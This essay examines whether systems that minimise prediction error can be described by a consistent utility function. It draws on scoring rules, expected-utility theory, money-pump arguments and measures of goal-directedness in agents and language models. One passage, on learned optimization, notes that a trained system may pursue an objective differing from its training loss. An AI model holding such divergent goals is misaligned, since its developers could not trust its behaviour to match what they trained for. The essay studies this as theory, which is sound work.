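# Can a system that minimises prediction error be described by a consistent utility function?

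## Prediction error, utility and consistency

A predictor is a system that produces forecasts, usually probabilities, and its success depends on how well they match what happens. Examples include weather services, statistical models of house prices and neural networks that guess the next word of a text. An expected-utility maximiser always chooses the option with the highest average utility, where a utility function gives each outcome a number and the average weights each number by the outcome's probability. Decision theorists use it as their standard model of something with a goal. Accurate prediction looks like a goal, but many predictors don't plan to reach it, in the sense of taking steps for their effect on a later result. A weather model, for example, doesn't affect the weather it forecasts. Can a utility function still describe such a system, and how much would anyone learn from the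 description?

Answering the question requires a measure of error, from statistics, and an account of consistent preference, from decision theory. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow can illustrate both.

### Squared and logarithmic error

Prediction error measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. For a rain forecast, the squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has an error of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

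Brier (1950) proposed this measure at the US Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that the usual ways of scoring forecasts tempted forecasters into "hedging", or announcing something other than what they expected. Brier added the squares for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double the ones above. The single-event form, which runs from 0 to 1, appears in *Brier Score*, a tutorial for a software library of forecast scores. Brier's example used ten forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. On his doubled scale, they scored 0.19 on average, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

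Logarithmic error looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. Rain gives −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and a dry day gives −ln 0.3 = 1.204. Both measures are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true probability and only by reporting it. They part company over confident mistakes:

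| Forecast of rain | Squared error, rain | Squared error, dry | Logarithmic error, rain | Logarithmic error, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Suppose a walker hears the forecast and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. In its version of this example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats rain and no rain as states, which the walker cannot control, and taking or leaving the umbrella as acts. The outcomes are the results she cares about for their own sake: being wet, being dry but carrying an umbrella, and being dry with her hands free. If these have utilities of 0, 5 and 10 respectively, taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. With a 70% chance of rain, leaving it has an expected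 utility of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she should take it.

A lottery is any probability distribution over outcomes, and leaving the umbrella at home is one: a 70% chance of getting wet and a 30% chance of the best outcome. The order of the three outcomes only requires the middle utility to be between 0 and 10, and lotteries determine the exact number. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured it by asking a person what chance of the best outcome, rather than the worst, they would accept in exchange for the middle one. A utility of 5 means that the walker is indifferent between the middle outcome and a 50% chance of the best. Someone who hates carrying umbrellas might be indifferent at 20%, which makes his middle utility 2. He ranks the outcomes in the same order as she does, but he leaves the umbrella at home because doing so has an expected utility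 of 3.

The forecaster also faces lotteries. If her 70% probability is correct, announcing it gives her a 70% chance of a squared error of 0.09 and a 30% chance of one of 0.49. If her utility is minus the squared error, her expected utility is −0.21. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that Bayesian statisticians often call scores utilities.

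"Minimise prediction error" does not pick out a utility function until somebody specifies how error is measured. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, while another always puts 99% on either rain or a dry day and is right four times in five. The second forecaster does better by squared error, averaging 0.196 against 0.25, but worse by logarithmic error, averaging 0.929 against 0.693. The two measures rank any two forecasts for a single day the same way but can rank lotteries differently, just as the two walkers agree about the order of the outcomes but disagree about lotteries.

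### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences an expected-utility calculation can represent. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. Write $L \succeq M$ when the system likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the result in this form: if the preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a function $u$ from outcomes to real numbers such that

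$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the probability of outcome $\omega$ under $L$. The converse is true as well: preferences that some such function represents satisfy all four axioms.

The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries the system prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is a stronger requirement for a predictor than it seems, because a forecaster chooses among forecasts and never faces most of the lotteries in the theorem, such as a coin flip between two particular errors. Treating her as indifferent wherever she has no view is an assumption, because indifference is a stronger condition than having no view.

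Transitivity rules out preference cycles. If a system ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it must rank A at least as high as C.

Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, spoils every gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that many people who balk at risking death for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Logarithmic error can break this axiom. A forecaster who gives rain a 0% chance has an infinite error if it rains, and no chance of an infinite error is small enough to be worth taking. The theorem therefore covers logarithmic error only for systems that never give probability zero to something that can happen.

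Under the independence axiom, a system that prefers L to M must also prefer "L on heads, N on tails" to "M on heads, N on tails", whatever N is. This is the axiom that people most famously break, as in a case due to the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 tickets. Option one pays 2,400 dollars whatever the ticket. Option two pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the sure 2,400 dollars. If tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Both before and after the change, those tickets pay the same under either option, so by independence they should not affect the choice. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices.

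The function $u$ is unique up to scale and zero point. Replacing it with $au + b$, where $a$ is positive, changes no preferences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a rescaling of this kind, and the same formula would turn the walker's utilities of 0, 5 and 10 into 32, 41 and 50. Brier's doubled scores are another example. No such rescaling turns squared error into logarithmic error, which is why the two can rank the bold forecaster differently.

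Here, a system is consistent if its preferences over a stated set of outcomes satisfy these axioms, so that one utility function represents all those preferences.

### A money pump

The best-known argument for satisfying the axioms is that a system which violates them can end up paying for what it could have had for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells a story from 1955 about a professor and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500 and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank matters more to him than the small difference in pay, but he prefers C to A because that difference is large. He holds A. The dean offers him C for a bribe of 20 dollars, then B in place of C for another 20, then A in place of B for another 20. The professor ends up with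 his original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

Gustafsson finds this simple version unconvincing. A professor who knew the whole series of offers in advance could see how it would end and turn some down. Gustafsson builds other versions that are meant to exploit agents with foresight too, and argues that they support completeness, transitivity and independence. He finds only something close to a money pump for continuity.

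Comparisons of forecasts can go round in a circle as well. Suppose a newspaper prefers whichever of two forecasters had the smaller error on most days, and three forecasters have these errors:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ada beats Ben on two of the three days, Ben beats Cleo on two, and Cleo beats Ada on two. If the newspaper will pay a small fee for each improvement, it can be charged repeatedly for going around this cycle, as the professor can. Ranking the forecasters by average error removes the cycle (all three tie at 0.2), because a ranking by a single number is always transitive.

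The threat of exploitation applies less to the forecasters themselves, because a money pump works only on an agent that accepts trades, and a system that only issues forecasts doesn't trade. Levine makes a related argument that competition may weed out agents whose preferences others can exploit, but this too applies mainly to systems that trade or compete. A pure predictor's consistency has to come from how people built or trained it.

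### Fitting, containing and being trained on an objective

The phrase "this system minimises prediction error" can mean three different things. It can mean that the system's behaviour fits a utility function, that the system contains such a function and uses it, or that somebody trained the system with a loss function, which is a formula for error that training is meant to lower.

Imagine three machines that forecast rain and all print "70%" this evening. The counting machine looks up past days with similar air pressure, finds that it rained on 70 out of 100, and prints that proportion. The searching machine uses the same records to calculate the expected squared error of every forecast from 0% to 100%, and prints the forecast with the lowest. The trained machine is a neural network whose engineers adjusted its internal numbers until its squared errors on many past days were small.

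The behaviour of all three machines fits the same utility function, the negative of the squared error, but only the searching machine certainly contains that function. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The searching machine meets this definition, but the counting machine does not, because it has no such objective. The procedure that produced the trained machine was an optimizer in this sense, but whether the resulting network is one too cannot be determined from the loss function. If a trained system does pursue an objective, that objective may differ from the one its engineers used. Levine notes that agents trained to maximise a reward often do not adopt that reward as their own effective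 utility, especially in surroundings unlike those of their training.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a system that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. The proof requires no assumptions about how the system works internally, so the theorem supports only the claim that a utility function fits the system's behaviour.

The standard modern example of a trained predictor is a base language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers adjust it to lower its average logarithmic error on a vast amount of human writing. If the model gives 70% to the token that does come next, its error is 0.357, the same as the weather forecaster's on a rainy day. "Base" means that the model has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chat assistant.

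### What counts as an outcome

Whether preferences are consistent depends on how the outcomes are defined. Suppose the only outcomes are rain and no rain. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, her squared error is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she does better if it rains. If she gives a 20% chance, her error is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't, so she does better if it stays dry. No single ranking of rain and no rain describes her preferences in both cases. But if each outcome is a pair made up of the forecast and the weather that followed, one utility function ranks every pair. That function is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the weather, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0.

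Similarly, Allais's choosers no longer violate independence if "nothing, after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing". The philosopher John Broome defends such redescriptions when the difference matters to the person choosing. Without a restriction like this, redescribing outcomes could make any behaviour consistent.

The right description of a predictor depends on what its forecasts can affect. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected-utility theory is plausible only when the choice of act does not change the probabilities of the states. A forecaster without influence meets this condition, since announcing a 70% chance of rain does not affect whether it rains. The condition fails when a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a weather service predicts what share of people will carry umbrellas tomorrow, publishing the prediction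 will change how many do.

The remaining case is a system that acts to make its predictions come true, like a forecaster who announces rain and then seeds the clouds. Some neuroscientists model creatures in roughly this way, representing the goal as a probability distribution over observations, called a goal distribution. If an outcome consists only of the forecast and the weather, a 100% forecast of rain followed by rain gets the top score whether or not the forecaster caused the rain. A utility function can assign different utilities to forecasting and cloud-seeding only if outcomes also include the cause of the rain.

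## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

If outcomes can include any amount of detail, an outcome can be a system's whole history, meaning everything it observed and did, in order. Every possible system then has a utility function over such histories that fits its behaviour. One such function assigns 1 to each history in which the system always does what it would actually do given its observations, and 0 to every other history.

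### A utility function for a forecaster and a rock

Daniel Dewey, who studied how artificial agents could learn what to value, gave one way to construct a utility function that fits any behaviour. Let $A$ be the rule that determines the system's next action from everything it has seen and done so far. Dewey's function gives a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one $A$ would have produced at that point, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows $A$ always gets 1, the highest possible utility. Dewey concluded that the set of such utility maximisers is the same as the set of all agents.

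Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, awards the point action by action:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system collects 1 at every step, and any system that behaves differently collects less.

Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain when the air pressure is low and 20% when it is high. Over three days of low, high and low pressure, she announces 70%, 20% and 70%, which earns 1 on Dewey's function and 3 on Shah's. If she had said 60% on the last day, she would have earned 0 and 2. Neither total depends on whether it rained. Functions built the same way can therefore fit a forecaster who announces 99% every day, or one who announces 20% before every storm. They can also fit a rock, which gets utility 1 for lying still and so always maximises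 its utility. An even simpler function gives every history utility 0, which makes every action optimal.

So the answer to the question as stated is trivially yes. Some utility function can describe a system that maximises prediction error as well as one that minimises it.

As Shah explains, most of the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concern lotteries, and an observer who knows exactly which history each action leads to sees no lotteries. Only transitivity remains, and ranking the history the system chose above those it passed up satisfies it. The theorem constrains behaviour more when the same outcomes appear in several gambles with known probabilities, as the sums of money do in Allais's case.

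The trivial function also can't be used to predict anything, because an observer must know what the system will do before they can work out which action is assigned the 1.

### Ruling out the trivial function

A utility function becomes informative when it is constrained so that it can't simply copy the behaviour, for example by limiting what utility may depend on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) lets an observer leave out the system's own actions and consider only other variables, such as where the system ends up. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) examines the related question of what conditions a goal must meet to be expressible as a sum of rewards over time.

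An observer can also require the function to be simple. Listing the right announcement for every possible sequence of pressure readings would take far longer than writing "keep the squared error low". Shah expects that a system that explicitly represents its utility function will usually behave in a goal-directed way, because only a fairly simple function can be represented explicitly.

Or the observer can test the function in new situations. The forecaster's past behaviour fits two descriptions equally well: she is trying to keep her error low, or she is just following a rule about barometers. Suppose the barometer breaks and reads low every day. If she is trying to keep her error low, she should eventually notice that the readings no longer help and change her forecasts, but if she is just following the rule, she will go on announcing 70%.

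### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure the first of these restrictions. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising $U$ than by guessing at random.

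The hypothesis has to allow for incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. So for each average utility that the system could achieve, the method finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a family of model agents, from hopeless to flawless, which assume nothing beyond a level of success. The score uses whichever member of the family predicts the real system best. For a single choice among $n$ actions,

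$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi'(D\mid S)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\pi'$ ranges over the model agents, $D$ is the action and $S$ is what the system observes.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. A model that gives each direction a probability of 50% averages −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. The calculation uses the logarithmic error of an observer's forecast of the mouse's actions.

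The rain forecaster gets different scores for different utility functions. Suppose she can announce only 70% or 20%, and these are the true chances of rain at low and high pressure. If she always announces the right one, she scores 0.69 for minus the squared error. She scores 0 for rain itself, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. A forecaster who always announces the wrong figure would also score 0.69 for minus the squared error. The measure gives the same score for consistently avoiding a goal as for consistently pursuing it, though MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign would distinguish the two.

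MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. With respect to the grid's own reward, the agent scored 2.4 when 10% of its actions were random and 0.008 when 90% were. They then tested an agent that played perfectly and enlarged the goal from one square to four. Its score with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one it was given predicted its moves better.

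The result depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the system's own actions count as outcomes, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for some utility function, as in the trivial construction. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model against the text it outputs gives little insight. The score also depends on the situations in which the observer measures the system. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early move takes them to different parts of the grid.

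### Agents and devices

An earlier test, from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), compares two descriptions of a system. The device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, and the agent description gives the function the system optimises. The test assigns each description a starting probability of one half and updates both probabilities with Bayes' rule as the system moves.

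A thermostat is a borderline case, since describing its mechanism ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, the goal description is much simpler. "It wants to win at Go" is very short, while the mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. That part of the program doesn't look any moves ahead, so a system can be easier to describe as an agent even if it doesn't plan.

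In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four balloons. The figures below are the negative log probabilities of the observed path under each description, so lower values indicate a better fit.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
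| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The gap of 6.85 for the straight path makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. On the poor route, the triangle took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, and the test still classified it as an agent. The test classified the wall-follower as a device, although an onlooker might say that it wants to avoid walls. But the only goals in the comparison were the four balloons, so avoiding walls was not an option. The results therefore depend on which goals and rules the observer includes.

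Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this relativity is unavoidable, and that such measures capture only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its best behaviour is the same as random behaviour. They accept that MacDermott's zero-score theorem may handle the stone example, but then describe a mouse in a grid where every path ends in a black hole. Whether the mouse can affect its utility depends on how the modeller defines the outcomes.

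The objection about fine-grained goals matters more for predictors. A player who wins a tennis match may have wanted only to win, or to win by a certain margin. Likewise, squared error and logarithmic error are both strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises her expected error only by reporting her true probabilities, so her honest reports can't show which of the two she is minimising.

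### Separating goals from ability

A low score on MEG can mean that a system isn't pursuing a goal or that it is bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{best performance its abilities allow}-\text{random performance}}.$$

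Suppose a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can, and measures the blocks with a noisy ruler. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm. If it manages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.5 because its tower is halfway between those heights. The researchers estimated each ability from a separate subtask. In March and April 2025 they tested eight language models, and most did not use their abilities fully. Models took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

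By this standard, a forecaster can be fully goal-directed despite having poor instruments, but not if they ignore half the output of an excellent weather model. But someone has to specify the task before using the measure, so it can't show what an unknown system is aiming at.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, as expected if it was responding to the task. But when the grid included a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Assuming that the model's goal is to reach the square predicts most of this behaviour,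 but not the moves towards the key.

The researchers also trained probes, which are small models that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Behavioural scores can't provide this kind of evidence, though a map with a goal marked on it is still some way from a utility function. As Arghal and colleagues report, Bellot and others proved in 2025 that there is a limit to what an observer can infer about a system's goal from its behaviour when the system's picture of the world differs from the real one, or when conditions change.

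### The argument from exploitation

Some writers on AI have argued that expected-utility maximisation needs no measuring, because any sufficiently capable system will arrive at it. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms, someone can lead it through a series of trades to a certain loss.
2. Highly capable systems will not be open to such losses, because developers and competition will weed out the weakness.
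3. So their preferences will satisfy the axioms, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they will behave as if maximising expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps people to predict what they will do.

The claim that violating an axiom leads to certain losses fails for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That is strange, but paying does lower the risk, so the loss isn't certain. A defender could drop continuity and settle for a weaker mathematical model of the agent.

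Completeness is more contentious. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem shows that agents who aren't expected-utility maximisers must be liable to pursue a strategy worse than another they could have followed. The representation theorems are not about losses. Money-pump arguments are, but Thornley points out that they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

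Suppose a weather office has a forecasting model that is good at rain. The office has no preference between this model and a second one that is good at snow, or between the snow model and an older version of the rain model, but it prefers the new rain model to the old one. No utility function fits these preferences, because the snow model's utility would have to equal those of both rain models. A trader could swap the new rain model for the snow model, then the snow model for the old rain model, and leave the office worse off. The office can prevent this money pump by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap, and the rule would never make it act against a preference. The money pump works only if past offers don't affect present choices.

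A critic commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the theorems exist and are plainly relevant to coherence, and that completeness is a reasonable requirement. The critic challenged Thornley to describe a capable, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously foolish. Others suggested a system that imitates human values, including their gaps, or one that takes a default action in unfamiliar conditions. The theorems do exist, but they assume complete preferences, so they can't show that a capable system will have them.

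The second premise overstates the pressure on capable systems. Exploitable preferences do no harm unless somebody knows about them and can offer the right trades, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose everything to a liar. Removing every inconsistency also takes computing power that might be more useful elsewhere. Successful companies keep boards that decide by majority vote, even though such boards can have cyclic preferences. These objections still allow the weaker claim that competition may push systems towards expected-utility maximisation in situations where exploitation is a real danger.

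Even if the first three steps were sound, the last would fail to constrain behaviour, because some utility function fits anything a system does. The professor who paid 60 dollars to get back his original contract maximises a utility function that values contract C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday. Saying that a system maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless we limit which utility functions are allowed. Setting those limits requires knowledge of the particular system, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

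### A system that is never offered trades

Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, but it hardly seems to have preferences, so talk of exploiting it makes little sense. Shah adds that a system could in principle understand how to bring about many outcomes and never act on that knowledge. Intelligence alone doesn't rule out such a system, though people would be unlikely to build one.

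A forecaster who never trades can still suffer something like a certain loss, measured in accuracy instead of money. Suppose she gives rain a 70% chance and a dry day a 50% chance, which add up to more than 100%. If we add the squared errors of the two forecasts, as Brier did, she scores 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. If she had announced 60% and 40%, she would have scored 0.32 and 0.72, so her error would have been lower in either case. This is a good reason for her probabilities to add up to 100%. But the extra error counts as a loss only if she already cares about squared error, so the example can't show that accuracy is her goal.

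## A forecaster that cannot affect what it forecasts

A weather forecaster has no influence on the rain, which makes her work easy to describe as a decision. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe the general case, in which a decision maker picks an act, an outcome follows, and the loss depends on both. They assume that "Nature takes no account of the action chosen", so each outcome has the same probability whichever act the decision maker picks. For the forecaster, the act is the probability she announces, the outcome is tomorrow's weather, and her utility is minus her error.

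### Why honesty gives the lowest expected error

Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is $p$ and announces $x$. Write $s(1,x)$ for her error if it rains and $s(0,x)$ for her error if it stays dry. The scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every $p$, her expected error $p\,s(1,x)+(1-p)\,s(0,x)$ is lowest at $x=p$ and nowhere else. For squared error, this expectation is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(x-p)^2,$$

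since both sides multiply out to $p-2px+x^2$. Nothing she announces can change $p(1-p)$, and $(x-p)^2$ is zero when $x=p$ and positive otherwise. So squared error is strictly proper.

With logarithmic error, announcing $x$ instead of $p$ adds

$$p\ln\frac{p}{x}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-x}$$

to the expected error. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is also zero when $x=p$ and positive otherwise. Levine describes the training of a base language model as pushing down a divergence of this kind, between the model's probabilities and the true distribution of human writing.

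If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, her expected errors are:

| Announced chance of rain | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 |

Some sensible-looking measures of error don't reward honesty. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Under this measure, the same forecaster expects an error of 0.42 if she honestly announces 70%, but only 0.30 if she announces 100%.

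Paying forecasters by a proper score can also fail to elicit honest forecasts if they dislike risk. Suppose our forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, receives one dollar minus her squared error, and has a utility equal to the square root of the payment. Announcing 70% gives her an expected utility of 0.882, while announcing 65% gives her 0.884, because the less extreme forecast raises her payment on a dry day, when it is lowest. The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that her utility is the score itself or a rescaling of it.

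An ideal passive forecaster always announces the probability with the lowest expected error given her beliefs, so she maximises expected utility, with minus the squared error as her utility function. This function can be written down without knowing what she will announce, and it rules out announcing 90% when she believes 70%, so the result is stronger than the trivial one that some utility function fits any behaviour.

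It rules this out only if an observer can know what she believes. An observer who infers her belief from the forecast will take 90% to mean that she believes 90%. That makes 90% her best announcement, so no single forecast can count against the description. Economists often accept this way of inferring beliefs. *Dual Scoring* notes that a person's behaviour can be consistent with a probability she doesn't perceive herself as holding. An observer who infers beliefs this way has to test the description on several forecasts together, which must all fit one probability distribution and change with the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

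### Many utility functions, the same forecasts

Squared and logarithmic error belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, which includes a strictly proper rule for every strictly convex function (one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the history of attempts to describe this family. John McCarthy characterised the proper rules for a finite set of outcomes in 1956, Savage used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of personal probability, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version of McCarthy's result.

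For a single event, such as rain, the construction starts with a bowl-shaped curve $\varphi$ over the probabilities from 0 to 1. When the forecaster announces a probability $x$, her score depends on the straight line that touches the curve at $x$. She gets the line's height at 1 if it rains and its height at 0 if it doesn't, so her expected score is its height at $p$, the probability she actually assigns to rain. The curve lies above each of these lines except where they touch, so the line that touches at $p$ is the highest one there, and she gets the highest expected score by announcing $p$.

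Squared error comes from the curve $\varphi(x)=x^2-x$. Its tangent at 0.9 has the value −0.25 at 0.7, where the curve has the value −0.21. Reversing the signs of these two values gives the expected scores in the table.

A forecaster who can announce any probability will make the same forecasts under every one of these rules. The rules differ in how much misreporting would add to her expected error. Under logarithmic error, someone who believes 70% and announces 90% adds 0.154, while someone who believes 90% and announces 70% adds only 0.116. Under squared error, both add 0.04. As Gneiting and Raftery report, Savage showed in 1971 that for forecasts of a single event this symmetry holds only for squared error and its rescalings. But an honest forecaster never misreports, so these differences can't be inferred from her forecasts.

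We also cannot infer from her forecasts which weather she prefers. Dawid (2006), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, points out that adding to the loss any quantity that depends only on the outcome does not change which act is best. Suppose her utility is minus her squared error, plus 100 if it rains. She cares far more about rain than about accuracy. But if she believes the chance of rain is 70%, the bonus adds 70 to the expected utility of every announcement, so she still announces 70%. She would reveal her preference for rain only if her forecast could affect the weather, because otherwise she never has to choose between a high chance of rain and a low one.

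### What a scoring rule values

The choice of rule still matters, because it determines which mistakes count most. Grünwald and Dawid show that almost any decision problem can be turned into a proper scoring rule by scoring each forecast according to the loss of someone who acts on it. The walker from the umbrella example, with her utilities of 0, 5 and 10, takes the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50%. A score based on her utility is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 55% and 95% both lead her to take it.

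A town's walkers might agree about the best and worst outcomes but have utilities for carrying an umbrella that are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the forecast is a 70% chance of rain, those with a utility above 3 take umbrellas. If it rains, the others get wet, and the average loss across the town, compared with perfect foresight, is 0.45. If it stays dry, those with umbrellas carried them needlessly, and the average loss is 2.45. Each loss is five times the forecast's squared error, which is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and the same ratio holds for every forecast.

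So a forecaster who minimises squared error does what would be best for this town. Logarithmic error gives much more weight to people at the extremes, such as those who want an umbrella even when the chance of rain is 1%, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### A forecaster with only two possible forecasts

A forecaster who can't announce what she believes has to choose between inaccurate forecasts, and her choice can show which rule she is using. For example, she may know that the chance of rain is 10% but have equipment that can display only 0.1% or 30%.

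| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.692 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.441 |

Average squared error is lower for 0.1% than for 30%, because 0.1% is closer to the actual 10% chance of rain. Average logarithmic error is lower for 30%, because announcing 0.1% gives an error of 6.9 on the one day in ten when it rains.

An observer could learn more by varying the chance of rain and noting where she switches from one forecast to the other. She switches at 15.05%, halfway between the two forecasts, if she minimises squared error, and at about 5.9% if she minimises logarithmic error. This resembles Ramsey's method of measuring the utility of a middle outcome by finding the gamble that a person considers equally good.

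Statistical models face similar limits when they have too few parameters to match the world exactly. Gneiting and Raftery describe fitting a model by choosing the parameter values with the best average score on past data. If some values match the true distribution, any strictly proper scoring rule should lead to them given enough data. If none do, the rule affects which values score best, so squared and logarithmic error can produce models that make different forecasts.

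### Changing the belief instead of the utility

The two-forecast test works only if the observer knows what the forecaster believes. Someone who displays 30% might believe the chance of rain is 10% and be minimising logarithmic error, or believe it is 20% and be minimising squared error.

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, shows how general this problem is. It concerns decision rules, which specify an act for each piece of evidence the decision maker might receive. Each rule has an average loss in each possible state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior, an assignment of probabilities to the states before the evidence arrives.

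With two states, the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each rule is a point, with its loss in one state on the horizontal axis and its loss in the other on the vertical axis. If the decision maker can also choose between rules at random, the points fill a region without dents or holes. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this region, so a straight line can pass through its point with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the prior odds of the two states. Dawid uses the same geometry, and one of his basic assumptions is that such a prior exists.

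In the two-forecast example, displaying 30% is admissible under squared error because its error on a rainy day is 0.49, compared with 0.998 for displaying 0.1%. The theorem therefore guarantees that some belief makes 30% the better choice, and any belief that puts the probability of rain above 15.05% does so.

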